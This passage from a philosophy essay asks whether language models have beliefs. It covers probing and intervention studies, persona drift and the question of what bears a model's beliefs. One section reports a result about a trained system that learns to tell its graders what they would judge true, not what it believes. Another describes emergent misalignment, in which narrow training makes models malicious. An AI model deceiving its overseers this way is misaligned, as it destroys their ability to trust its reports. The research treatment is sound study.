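Geiger and colleagues prefer a different restriction. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network carries out every algorithm that some map matches to it, but they deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does. We usually want to be able to use an explanation to predict what will happen in cases we haven't seen. If a child solves the picture puzzle by comparing B1 with B2, she should also be able to solve it when arrows pointing up and down replace the faces. If she can't, she probably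 wasn't using that method.

This requirement does rule out some bad maps. In the 2025 experiment, a map found with one set of names failed when tested on another. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, provide more positive evidence. In one of their five tasks, the model had to judge whether an item's price fell between two limits, and they made prompts unfamiliar by changing irrelevant details, such as replacing dollars with Turkish lira. They copied the state that normally carries the key variable from a run on an unfamiliar prompt into runs on familiar prompts. If the model still gave the answer it had given to the unfamiliar prompt, they predicted that this answer was correct. This method beat earlier ones, including those that used the model's own confidence, by an average of 13.84% on unfamiliar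 inputs.

So a state's causal role can tell researchers about cases well beyond the examples they used to find it. But testing new examples of the same kind isn't enough, since the suspicious state in the addition experiment also worked on new sums. Tests for belief should involve different uses of the state. If researchers find a state by asking quiz questions about capitals, swapping it should also change where the model sends a letter and which train it books, and deleting it should disrupt all of these.

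Several states might still pass the tests. This would be harmless if they all held copies of the same information, although Lewis's definition would then have to allow "belief" to name all of them together. The problem would be more serious if one state made the hotel Clouseau's reason and another made the train his reason.

A researcher who always chose the map with the closest fit would also never find a false belief. Suppose a network handles the picture puzzle well but treats one mismatched pair as a match. We could say that it misrepresents that pair, or we could replace B1 with a variable that means "the pictures match, or they are this particular pair". The new causal model fits the network perfectly, and the response no longer counts as a mistake. This is Fodor's *dog or fox* problem again. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we may prefer the simpler model because it predicts better,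 or because the larger system treats the odd response as an error and tends to correct it.

### Does the 2026 impossibility result apply?

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider developers who reward an AI system for correct answers and hope that it will honestly report what it believes. The system might instead learn to say whatever the people marking its answers would judge to be true. If the markers make no mistakes during training, both policies earn full marks. The policies give different answers only later, for instance when the system reviews code with a flaw too subtle for the markers to notice. The paper proves that no training method that relies only on the system's behaviour can guarantee the honest policy if the markers would make a mistake in some situation outside training.

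The theorem leaves open whether experiments on internal states can identify beliefs. It is about what training produces, and it assumes that the system has beliefs, in the form of a causal model of the world. Methods that examine the system's internal states don't rely only on behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to give feedback. But training a probe involves a similar ambiguity. If people's labels are all correct, a probe for what is true and a probe for what people would call true will fit them equally well.

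### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that present probes could also be finding the wrong attitude, such as acceptance instead of belief. Following Michael Bratman, they use "acceptance" for treating something as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. Suppose Ada has heard a rumour of a rail strike and thinks it is probably false. If she is meeting a friend for coffee in Paris, she books a train for that morning. If she has a job interview there, she plans as though the trains won't run and travels the night before. Her evidence and her belief about the strike are the same in both cases, but she accepts that the trains won't run only when she has an interview, because she has more to lose by missing it.

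Friedman and Duede think that an acceptance could satisfy much of what Herrmann and Levinstein require of belief. It guides behaviour, it can be about any subject, and it has to fit to some extent with the other things a person accepts. A truth probe therefore can't show whether a state is a belief or an acceptance. They add that some philosophers think beliefs themselves are fragmented, so that different contexts bring out different ones. If that is right, a state that changes with context might still be a belief.

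They conclude that researchers need to observe models across many situations, using internal methods as one tool among others. That seems right about the probes, but it doesn't count against causal-role accounts. Belief and acceptance have different causes, so a full description of their causal roles would distinguish them. A researcher could give a model the same evidence about the strike while varying the consequences of missing the train, then vary the evidence while keeping the consequences fixed. A belief-like state should respond mainly to the evidence, while an acceptance should also respond to the consequences.

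### Belief without a search for an inner state

Some philosophers would stop looking for a single state that is the belief. According to interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. An interpretationist can therefore say that Dennett's chess program really thought it should get its queen out early.

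The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a related view, superficialism, in *Superficialism about Belief* (2020). On this view, to believe something is to match a "dispositional stereotype" closely enough. For the belief that Paris is the capital of France, the stereotype might include saying so when asked, inferring that the parliament is probably there, and feeling surprised by a letter from a ministry in Lyon. The stereotype can thus include reasoning and feelings as well as outward behaviour.

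A person can match a stereotype partly, so Schwitzgebel can say that Mrs T, with her failing memory, half believed that McKinley was assassinated. He thinks his view handles such cases better than theories of stored representations do. Moore and Botterill (2023) dispute his account in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. The stereotype is also hard to apply to language models, because nobody knows whether they feel surprise or anything else. They might match only the behavioural part of it.

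### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder turned the interpretationist idea into an experiment. They tested nine language models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In one, the model read a patient's profile and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it judged one of the players after reading part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

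For each case, the model answered sixteen separate prompts. In three, it judged how likely the event was, by giving a number or choosing among five ranges or five descriptions. In the other thirteen, it made a decision. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve came in three forms that should lead to the same choices. The first form was a bet that wins *r* points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise, which is worth taking when the probability of illness is above 1/(*r* + 1). With *r* = 2, this threshold is one third. The second form gave the threshold directly, and the third described missing a sick patient as, in this example, twice as bad as screening a healthy one.

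The researchers then supposed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all sixteen answers in a given case. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, they used the formula

> log odds of "yes" = α_j + β_j × log odds of *z*

where β_j is positive, so a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. If *z* is 0.8, its odds are 4 to 1. With α_j = 0 and β_j = 2, the odds of "yes" are 4², or 16 to 1, and the model should say "yes" about 94% of the time. The number the model gives when asked for a probability should equal *z* on average, which fixes the scale.

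The formulas need to be simple for the same reason the maps do. Smolin and Wilder note that one number could encode any behaviour if the formulas were flexible enough. They tried more flexible curves and a second hidden number, but neither improved the predictions.

To test the formula, the researchers estimated *z* in new cases from the three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then estimated *z* from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. They scored the predictions by how often they ranked two cases in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. The strongest models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and *z* accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weak models scored much lower. The researchers also fitted the formula to two domains and two forms of decision, then applied it to the third domain and third form. The predictions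 remained accurate for the strongest models, but accuracy fell considerably for weaker ones.

Weak models were also more sensitive to wording. They often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision worded differently, while the strongest models came close to the thresholds they were given. In the best models, a single stated probability was over 90% as predictive as all the answers combined. Asking such a model how likely something is may therefore be a good way to predict what it will do.

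These results also bear on acceptance. The decision prompts varied the stakes, from a bet at 2 to 1 to one at 19 to 1, but kept the evidence about the patient the same. In the strongest models, the stakes changed the choice about as much as they should have, and one value of *z* still fitted all the answers, as we would expect if *z* measured something like belief. However, the stakes were only described in a prompt, and a model might behave differently when it could fail at a task it is carrying out.

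### A cause or a summary?

*z* could predict the model's answers even if nothing inside the model corresponded to it. Imagine a system that reads the patient's age, blood pressure and medical history, computes a single risk, and compares it with whatever threshold the prompt implies. In this system, *z* describes a cause of the answers. A second system might instead have sixteen separate procedures, each of which goes straight from the patient's details to an answer. If all sixteen weigh the details in about the same way, a single number will predict the second system's answers just as well, but it will only summarise a pattern in them.

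The number couldn't stand for one particular event in the model either, because each answer came from a separate run. If *z* corresponds to an inner cause, it must be a type of state that recurs across runs. (Different runs on the same case also reached somewhat different probabilities, which raises the question of whether the belief belongs to the model or to the individual run.)

For Fodor, the difference between the two systems matters because only the first has an inner state that could be a belief about the patient's risk. The second only behaves as if it had one, like the chess program with its queen. An interpretationist would say that both systems believe the patient is probably ill, since supposing that they do predicts their behaviour equally well. Smolin and Wilder don't take a position on whether belief needs a particular kind of inner state, but they think researchers can use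 behavioural work to learn which pattern to look for inside a system.

Their formula could serve as the causal model in a swap test. Researchers could look for a state that varies with *z*, take it from a run on a high-risk patient, and insert it into a run on a low-risk one. If the network has a single risk state, the swap should raise the stated probability and shift the bets and screening decisions by the amounts the formula predicts. Deleting the state should disrupt all three.

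Interpretationists face the uniqueness problem even if they study only behaviour. Suppose a model puts a player's chance of being the werewolf at 60% but refuses a favourable bet. It might not hold the belief it stated, or it might hold that belief and dislike risk, an explanation that Smolin and Wilder allow for. The same behaviour then supports two combinations of belief and desire. More prompts could help to decide between them, just as more interventions could help to decide between two internal states.

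An interpretationist also has a practical reason to care which of the two systems a model resembles. Suppose engineers retrain the model to give a lower probability of kidney disease for patients over seventy. If it has one risk state, the change would probably carry over to its bets and screening decisions. If it has sixteen procedures, the change might affect only the answer they trained, and the interpretationist could then no longer predict what the model does from a single probability.

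## Does a model keep the same belief from one conversation to the next?

Suppose a model tells one user on Monday and another on Tuesday that Paris is the capital of France. The weights are the same on both days, but the model computes new activation vectors each time, so we need a criterion for whether Monday's and Tuesday's states are the same belief.

### What could stay the same

It can't be the exact vector, which depends on everything earlier in the conversation. The same sentence gets one vector after a question about train fares and another after a recipe for onion soup. Even when a second server recomputes the same conversation, rounding can cause tiny differences, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) note in *Where is the Mind?*

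There are four looser candidates:

- *Same direction.* The two vectors have the same score along a fixed direction, such as a truth direction.
- *Same region.* The two vectors lie closer to each other than to the vectors for other claims.
- *Same causal role.* The two states have the same typical causes and effects.
- *Same truth condition.* Both states are correct if and only if Paris is the capital of France.

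Two states can have the same truth score without being the same belief, since "Lima is in Peru" can score the same as "Paris is in France". A region of activation space can also reflect the subject matter, but someone has to decide how close two states must be, and a small distance between them might greatly change what later layers compute. A shared truth condition isn't enough either, because accepting that Paris is the capital of France and denying it involve the same condition. It could establish only whether two states have the same content.

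The remaining criterion is causal role, which a functionalist would use anyway. Causal roles are easier to compare between two conversations with one model than between two people. Fodor's test for whether two states are of the same type works across machines only if they run the same program, and two conversations with one model meet that condition. Researchers could copy the state from Monday's conversation into Tuesday's and check whether the model still books the right train.

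A toy example shows how direction and role can come apart. Suppose the sentence about Paris has these vectors:

```
after a chat about trains               (4, 2,  1)
after a request for opposite answers    (4, 2, -3)
```

A probe that adds the first two numbers gives 6 both times. But if the later layers output "true" when the third number is positive and "false" when it is negative, the model gives opposite answers. Those answers don't show that the belief has changed. A child playing a game of opposites, for example, says that snow is black because she believes it is white. The belief is the same only if the state would have the same effects given the same aims, and the answer alone doesn't show whether it would.

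### Opposite day

Real truth directions are less steady than the one in this example. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model from Google. They found a "factuality" direction as follows:

1. They had a language model write yes-or-no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was right. "Yes" was therefore right as often as "No".
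2. They gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation vector while it processed that answer.
3. They trained a probe on 90% of the questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones, and kept the rest for testing.

Because the researchers supplied both answers, they could see how the model represented an answer it would never have given.

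They summed up the results in a margin score. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one, then added up the differences. With made-up scores for two questions, the calculation looks like this:

```
                                  before         after
                                Yes    No      Yes    No
Can sound cross a vacuum?       -2      3       2     -2
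Are you a language model?        1     -2       1      0
```

The right answers are "No" and "Yes". Before the conversation, the differences are 3 − (−2) = 5 and 1 − (−2) = 3, so the margin is 8. Afterwards they are −2 − 2 = −4 and 1 − 0 = 1, so the margin is −3. A negative margin means the probe now tends to rate wrong answers as more factual than right ones, though not necessarily on every question. Here it still rates the right answer higher on the second question.

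In the first test, a user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of each real answer. In its scripted reply, the model plays along by saying that it is not opposite day, so it won't. Two reversed answers follow, including the claim that the Earth is a million times larger than the sun. The probe separated right from wrong answers cleanly before this exchange and much less well after the announcement. By the end, it classed right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right. A direction that separated ethical from unethical answers also flipped. Gemma's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 11.8%.

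Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction marked whatever answer the model treated as the correct thing to say, which is normally the true one. They therefore trained new probes to identify the factual answer both with and without the opposite-day prompt, and used these in their main experiments.

The new direction flipped as well, but more selectively. The researchers replayed two long conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe still sorted general facts correctly, and Gemma still answered 95% of them correctly after either conversation. On questions about the topic of the conversation, the margin became negative. Gemma's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero, and on the consciousness questions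 from 86.4% to 36.4%. (The chakra result is easier to interpret, since the second set of questions counts it as a fact that the model has no experiences.)

Several variations help to explain the flip:

- When Gemma produced its own side of the consciousness conversation, the result was much the same.
- In a scripted argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the direction swung back and forth as the model took each side.
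- Science fiction that the user had openly asked for had much less effect, even when the story was about a language model becoming conscious.
- When a final exchange had the model criticise what it had said about chakras, the margin recovered part of the way.

The smallest model tested, with 4 billion parameters, showed little change, while one with 12 billion showed clear signs of flipping.

These probes read the vector after the answer was in place, so the experiment can't show that the state caused the answer. In a separate test, the researchers found a direction in the activations just before the answer that pushed Gemma towards "Yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same push made "No" more likely on the chakra questions, though after the consciousness conversation it still pushed towards "Yes". The same direction can therefore have different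 effects, so it isn't enough to identify two states as the same belief, even within one conversation.

### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for the same kind of change in models that played historical characters. The characters were ten real people, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected false claims that the character would have believed. One of Darwin's was that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. They compared these with false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

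They turned the model into the character in four ways. The lightest was a prompt describing the character. They also tried giving the model up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, and training it on 300 answers written in character. The most thorough method, Open Character Training, started with a short document describing the character's voice and outlook. They then trained the model to prefer answers that fitted the document over its own answers, and also trained it on descriptions of itself written as the character.

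For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow data, such as bad medical advice, makes it malicious in general. The false claims in this case included denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people who committed them.

A prompt was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time. It did much less to the truth scores. Scores fell for every kind of statement, though they fell least for claims the character would have believed. The results for the trained versions of Llama were:

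| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim | Cosine with original truth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% | 0.82 or 0.97 |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% | 0.40 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% | 0.58 |

The first column uses a scale on which ordinary false statements average 0 and ordinary true ones average 1. For the next two columns, the researchers adapted the tests Slocum and colleagues had used for implanted facts. They presented the claim as something the model had said, then either replied that many experts disagree or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

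After light training, the model thus played the character fluently but showed little commitment to the character's errors. It often withdrew a false claim while staying in character, as a Victorian naturalist might on hearing better evidence. When a claim was true and the character would have accepted it, the model defended it 64.9% of the time. After this training, the character's false beliefs scored only 0.43 on the truth scale. They had scored nearly as high before it, perhaps because outdated science is more plausible than an ordinary falsehood.

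The deeper methods had larger effects. Models with emergent misalignment defended false claims more often than ordinary truths (56% versus 35% in Llama), so the training had not simply made them more likely to defend any claim. After Open Character Training, Llama denied modern facts that its character would not know 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

The rows of the table aren't fully comparable. The 0.28 figure is for claims about historical atrocities, while the percentages beside it cover 390 false claims of thirteen kinds. Sturgeon and colleagues give 0.124 as the shift for Open Character Training, but elsewhere the same number is the difference between the shifts for claims the character would have believed and claims it would have rejected. The order of the methods is more reliable than the exact size of the gaps between them.

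The last column gives the cosine of the angle by which training rotated the truth direction, so 1 means no rotation and 0 means a right angle. A cosine of 0.58 is an angle of about 55 degrees, and 0.40 is about 66. For light training, Sturgeon and colleagues give two figures, equivalent to about 35 and 14 degrees. They suggest that the large rotation under emergent misalignment fits the idea that such misalignment gives a model a different worldview, while role-play selects a character the model already contains. But Open Character Training rotated the direction further while moving the truth scores less, so rotation is a poor measure of how much a model's beliefs have changed.

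Replaying a conversation reversed truth scores in Gemma, but prompting Llama to be Darwin did not reverse them. There are two possible reasons for this difference. The more likely one is that the replayed conversations contained many earlier claims on the topic of the questions, while the prompt only described a character. The other is that Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's turn, whereas Lampinen and colleagues examined the model's own reply. This is less likely because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they placed statements in the model's turn. Testing both kinds of context on one model with the same probe would help settle which explanation is right.

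### Three explanations of a flip

When a chatbot's truth score for a claim about chakras changes sign, at least three things could have happened.

*The belief changed.* Someone who spends an hour with a persuasive healer may come to believe in chakras, and a model's beliefs might also change in response to what it reads. If so, the new state should have the effects of a belief outside the exchange that produced it. The model should rely on it when planning a treatment or assessing a medical study, and strong counter-evidence should affect it more than a change of role does. The scripted argument fits this explanation badly. Although its two sides exchanged arguments, a thinker following the evidence would be unlikely to change her mind every time the speaker changed.

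*The direction came to mean something else.* This is the best explanation of the opposite day result, where Gemma's scores flipped even for basic science. Three short exchanges are unlikely to have erased the model's knowledge of physics. The simplest version of this explanation doesn't fit the chakra result. If the direction had switched from marking truth to marking falsehood, the scores for general facts should have flipped too, and they didn't.

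On a subtler version, the direction always marked what the current speaker would affirm. A chatbot that thinks it is a god still agrees that sound can't cross a vacuum, so general facts would keep their positions along the direction. Testing this requires claims that the speaker is wrong about. Sturgeon and colleagues used such claims and found that the direction separating what a character would believe from what it would reject was almost exactly at right angles to their truth direction. That result counts against the subtler version, although they used a different model and probe.

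When training has changed the weights, researchers can also train a new probe on settled facts and compare it with the old one. For emergent misalignment, the old probe showed a shift at least as large as the new one, so rotation can't have created the shift. For Open Character Training, both probes showed the character's false beliefs moving towards "true", but only the new probe showed modern facts moving towards "false". The model's denials of those facts support the new probe's reading. However, a new probe finds whatever now separates the labelled facts, and only the role this plays in the model's reasoning could show that it is the same mark as before.

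*Another believer is speaking.* An actor who plays a flat-earther hasn't changed her mind about the Earth, and on this explanation the chakra enthusiast's beliefs belong to a character. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play to explain their results, partly because the direction swung back and forth during the argument. It would help to know how separate the two sides' beliefs are. Suppose one side mentions in passing that the French parliament has moved to Lyon. If the other side later addresses a letter to the parliament in Lyon, the two share at least that belief. The case for two believers is better if each side combines its own claims in inference but never combines them with the other side's.

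The first and third explanations may still fit the same behaviour. Whether one believer changed its mind or a second replaced it depends partly on what counts as one believer.

### Whose belief is it?

Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects the most obvious bearer of a belief, the model itself, because a model is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation, and because its behaviour varies too much from one context to another. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one reply in a conversation may come from New York and the next from Texas, and a single chip may be working on many conversations at once.

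This leaves the *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing takes place. Chalmers prefers the *thread*, a series of virtual instances that each continue the conversation from the one before. If a chatbot service switches to another model mid-conversation, the virtual instance ends but the thread can continue. The abstract of his *Selfridge Lecture* at Lehigh University describes the things we talk to as "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". He credits them with at least "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether they really believe anything.

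Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who are interpretationists, reach a similar conclusion. They look for whatever we can predict best by assigning it a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires. The model as a whole fails this test because its behavior varies so much between conversations. A single instance is easier to predict this way, and they expect it to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue the goals in its prompt.

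Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation in the required way. He compares the situation to seeing a new doctor at every appointment, where even detailed notes don't turn the new doctor into the old one. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* quotes this comparison and replies that it would be fair only if each new doctor had exactly the same brain and past experiences as the last, and that it would then be much less obvious that nobody persists.

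Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by looking at how a model processes its transcript. The model stores vectors for every piece of text, and a mechanism called attention links later steps to them. In Llama 3 70B, the step after the first hundred pieces can draw on 64,000 such links. If Ada mentions at the start of a chat that she is in Lyon, the model's tenth reply can use what it computed when it read her message. When a conversation moves to another server, the same model normally recomputes these vectors from the transcript and gets almost the same ones, but a different model has to compute its own. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that switching models brings in a new mind, and they prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

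They also propose two bearers based on personas, by which they mean stable characters that a model can return to. One of their examples is "Aura", a chatbot character that claims to be conscious and tends to appear in long conversations about the model's inner life. On the *instance-persona* view, a conversation that drifts from the usual assistant to Aura contains two minds, one after the other. On the *model-persona* view, every appearance of Aura in a given model belongs to a single mind.

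The researchers' own small experiment supports the idea that a persona has a continuing cause. After an Aura conversation, they asked Qwen 3 32B ten times who it was, and each time it called itself a "ghost in the machine". They then shifted the stored vectors for the model's earlier replies towards the usual assistant, without changing the text. After this edit, the model called itself a language model in all ten answers.

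Whether a belief lasts from Monday to Tuesday depends on what bears it. If the bearer is a conversation, no belief carries over. Ada's chatbot and Bruno's are then two believers that can share a type of belief, as Ada and Bruno might, though the chatbots have identical weights. If the bearer is the model, one stored belief can last through both days. On the model-persona view, a belief lasts as long as the same persona comes back, but Aura may then accept a claim in one conversation and its opposite in another. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times, except that the conversations are parallel branches.

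Some beliefs may belong to the model and others to a single conversation. The general facts in Lampinen's experiment survived two very strange conversations almost intact, which is a reason to say that the model believes them, at least in the stored sense. What Ada says about her travel plans affects only her own conversation, so a belief about them belongs to that conversation. The weak point of this division is that desires may belong only to conversations, which would leave the model with stored beliefs but no desires.

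Some beliefs may be even more local. Smolin and Wilder let a model begin reasoning about a case, started several independent continuations from the same point, and compared the probabilities each reached. Judgements changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on, so it can be useful to attribute a judgement to one run rather than to the model.

### People who believe different things in different places

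People's answers also vary with context. Smolin and Wilder point out that people give conflicting answers when a question is reworded, and that their degrees of belief don't obey the laws of probability. We don't conclude from these inconsistencies that a different person is answering.

Some human cases resemble the chakra conversation. Suppose Bruno takes horoscopes seriously at his mother's table on Sundays and laughs at them in the office on Mondays, and is sincere both times. On the view that beliefs are fragmented, he has two conflicting beliefs, one for each setting. He is still one person, and we don't usually count two people even after a radical change of character. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, became impulsive and difficult after an iron rod passed through his brain. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but the standard view is that he was the same person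 before and after the accident.

Beckmann and Butlin think a defender of personas can discount the continuity of Gage's body, since hardware matters so little to a chatbot. They find his memory harder to discount. Gage remembered his life before the accident, and Aura likewise has access to everything the assistant computed earlier in the same conversation. This supports the view that there is one bearer throughout a conversation, even when the character changes.

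The main difference between Bruno and a model in two conversations is that on Monday Bruno can remember what he said on Sunday, notice the conflict and give up one of the two opinions. A chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations can't do this, but an agent with a memory file could. If researchers put both of its answers about chakras in the file, they could see whether it settled on one or went on agreeing with whoever it was talking to.

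## Can similarity of content do the work of sameness?

Ada's and Bruno's beliefs about Paris may fail every strict test for having the same content and still be quite similar. Stich thought similarity of content was enough for psychology. Neural networks seem to make his idea more precise, because their states are vectors, and the distance between any two vectors in the same space can be measured. Paul Churchland built a theory of meaning on such distances. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) replied that similar contents can't serve the purposes for which we need shared contents, and that Churchland hadn't explained what makes contents similar.

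### Concepts as places on a map

The activity of a group of neurons, such as Network A's four hidden units, corresponds to a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. As a network learns to recognise faces, it comes to place similar faces at nearby points. *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026), by one of Churchland's former doctoral students, describes this space as a map of similarities and differences, on which a concept is a dense region. In a network that sorts faces into male and female, typical faces lie well inside one region or the other, and ambiguous ones near the border. The author thinks this picture also fits today's language models, since they too consist of layers of units with weighted connections.

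In *Neurophilosophy at Work*, Churchland (2007) meant this to replace the idea that thinking is basically manipulating sentence-like states. It also suggests how to compare one person's concepts with another's: two concepts mean similar things if they have similar positions. Churchland (2009), in *Neurosemantics*, calls the problem of making such comparisons perennial.

A toy example from Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, shows how to measure this for words. It counts how often each of three words occurs near three others:

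```
          "paws"   "bark"   "wing"
dog         50       77        3
cat         48        4        2
bird         0       10       47
```

The cosine of the angle between two rows is a common measure of their similarity. To find it for "dog" and "cat", multiply the matching numbers, add the results, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

> (50 × 48 + 77 × 4 + 3 × 2) / (91.9 × 48.2) = 0.61

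The cosine between "dog" and "bird" is 0.21, and the cosine between "cat" and "bird" is 0.06. By this measure, "cat" is much closer in meaning to "dog" than to "bird".

### Truth, composition and translation

Fodor and Lepore ask what use a notion of similar meaning would be. They expect a theory of meaning to explain when sentences are true, how the meaning of a whole depends on its parts, what a good translation preserves, and why people act as they do. In their view, similarity of meaning could not explain any of these, even if sameness of meaning could.

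Their example for truth is "Nixon is dead". The usual theory pairs "Nixon" with Nixon and "is dead" with the property of being dead, so the sentence is true if and only if Nixon is dead. A theory based on similarity would presumably pair "is dead" with a range of properties that resemble being dead, such as being in a coma on one's deathbed, so the sentence could count as true while Nixon was still alive. Requiring only rough truth doesn't solve the problem, because dogs are similar to cats, yet it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats.

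Vectors have the same problem. In Smolensky's scheme, the vectors for "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry" have a cosine of 0.67, but either sentence could be true without the other. So similarity can't supply truth conditions, though it may not have to. In a footnote, Fodor and Lepore assume that their opponents will keep the ordinary notion of two expressions applying to exactly the same things, and they know of no proposal to replace it.

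The argument about composition starts from phrases such as "brown dog" and "brown cat", which we understand because "brown" contributes the same thing to both. More generally, whatever is part of a word's meaning is part of the meaning of any sentence that contains the word. Fodor and Lepore claim that this rule fails if we replace "is part of" with "is similar to part of". They compare a sentence about a leopard on a mat with one about an explosion that did a lot of damage. "Cat" is similar in meaning to "leopard", because both animals are felines. The two sentences are also similar, because both mention something dangerous. But "cat" isn't similar to anything in the sentence about the explosion.

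This example doesn't break the rule, which is about a word and a sentence that contains it. The sentence about the explosion contains neither "cat" nor the sentence about the leopard. The example shows only that A can resemble B, and B resemble C, without A resembling C.

It would be more useful to ask whether similar parts make similar wholes. In Smolensky's scheme they do. Ada's vector for Jerry was (1, 2). Suppose Bruno's is (1.1, 2), which is 0.1 away. Binding each to the role of lover, (0.6, 0.8), gives:

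```
Ada                Bruno
[0.6   0.8]        [0.66  0.88]
[1.2   1.6]        [1.2   1.6 ]
```

The two matrices differ by 0.06 and 0.08 in the top row, a distance of √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.1. If the rest of the sentence is the same for both people, their vectors for the whole sentence are also 0.1 apart. So vectors can combine without magnifying small differences. But a small difference may still affect whether the sentence is true, because if Jerry has a twin, the representations of the two brothers could be only 0.1 apart.

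Fodor and Lepore argue that translation requires sameness of content, although similarity seems more promising here because few words have exact equivalents in other languages. They point out that a language has infinitely many sentences, while a dictionary is finite. A translation scheme therefore has to list pairs of words, such as "chat" and "cat", and add rules for building sentences out of them. Translation thus depends on composition, which they take to require sameness.

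If similarity is preserved under composition, this argument is weaker than it looks. Translators also work with words that match only inexactly. Grindrod and colleagues mention Ferdinand de Saussure's example of "mouton", which covers both the animal and its meat, where English has "sheep" and "mutton". A translator writes "sheep" if the mouton is in a field and "mutton" if it is on a plate. No single English word matches "mouton", but the translated sentences are true in the same circumstances as the French ones. Translation therefore doesn't require words with exactly the same meaning, as long as something else determines what the sentences are about.

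### Diamonds and imitations

The argument about action concerns a principle that Fodor thinks most psychological explanations rely on. If you want P, believe that you won't get P unless Q, and believe you can bring about Q, then other things being equal you will try to bring about Q. Applied to Ada:

1. Ada wants to own a diamond.
2. She believes that she won't own a diamond unless she goes to the jeweller's.
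3. So she goes to the jeweller's.

The desire and the belief share the content that Ada owns a diamond, so the trip is a way to get what she wants. Fodor and Lepore ask what happens if the contents are only similar. Their example is the imitation diamond, which manufacturers make to be as much like a diamond as possible:

1. Ada wants to own a diamond.
2. She believes that she won't own an imitation diamond unless she goes to the market stall.
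3. So she goes to the market stall.

Here step 3 doesn't follow. The trip would get her an imitation, which wouldn't satisfy her desire. We could repair the inference by adding that an imitation would do just as well for Ada. That might be true if she wanted to sparkle at a party, but not if she wanted something to sell. The stones are equally similar in both cases, but whether they are alike in the respect she cares about depends on what she wants the stone for.

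Unlike identical things, which have everything in common, similar things are alike only in some respects. Minds also often need to treat similar things very differently. Fodor and Lepore give the example of a landscape with a tiger in it, which can look much like one without a tiger because the stripes help to camouflage the animal.

This argument seems right about a single mind, but it doesn't show that two minds must share contents. The belief and desire that have to match belong to the same person, as in the case of Fred's flattering letter.

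Even in one network the match is unlikely to be exact, because the vector for owning a diamond will vary a little with context. Digital circuits have a similar problem and solve it by treating every voltage within a certain range as the same symbol. A network could likewise treat all the vectors in a region alike. The inference would then depend on whether two vectors were in the same region, and closeness would matter only because close vectors tend to be. Researchers could look for the region's edge by moving the vector for "diamond" towards the vector for "imitation diamond" in small steps until the model started recommending the market stall.

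### Who chooses the axes?

Fodor and Lepore also doubt that Churchland has a usable notion of similarity, because distances depend on the choice of axes. Faces that look alike may well be close together in a space with an axis for nose width, but they may not be if we replace that axis with one for the weight of the face's owner. It is also unclear why we should place apples by their colour rather than red by the fruit that has it. The space can't explain what its own axes mean, so each added axis leaves it with less to explain. At the extreme, each concept has its own axis, and we learn from the theory only that DOG means *dog*.

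The axes have to get their meaning from somewhere. If APPLE gets its content from its position on an axis for redness, that axis can't get its content from its relation to apples without circularity. Placing the axis in a further space only raises the same question about the axes of that space. According to Fodor and Lepore, Churchland came to think that the axes get their meaning from causal connections with the world. They ask why DOG couldn't get its meaning from dogs in the same way, without a space. This question is less of a problem for a theory on which a concept has both a causal connection to the world and a position among other concepts than for one on which position is all there is to content.

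Comparing two people is harder still, because their spaces may have different axes. In an example from Fodor and Lepore, one person thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. With some made-up numbers, their concepts of Nebraska might be:

```
          flatness    cold winters    nearness to Guadalajara
Ada         0.9           0.6                  -
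Bruno       0.9           0.6                 0.4
```

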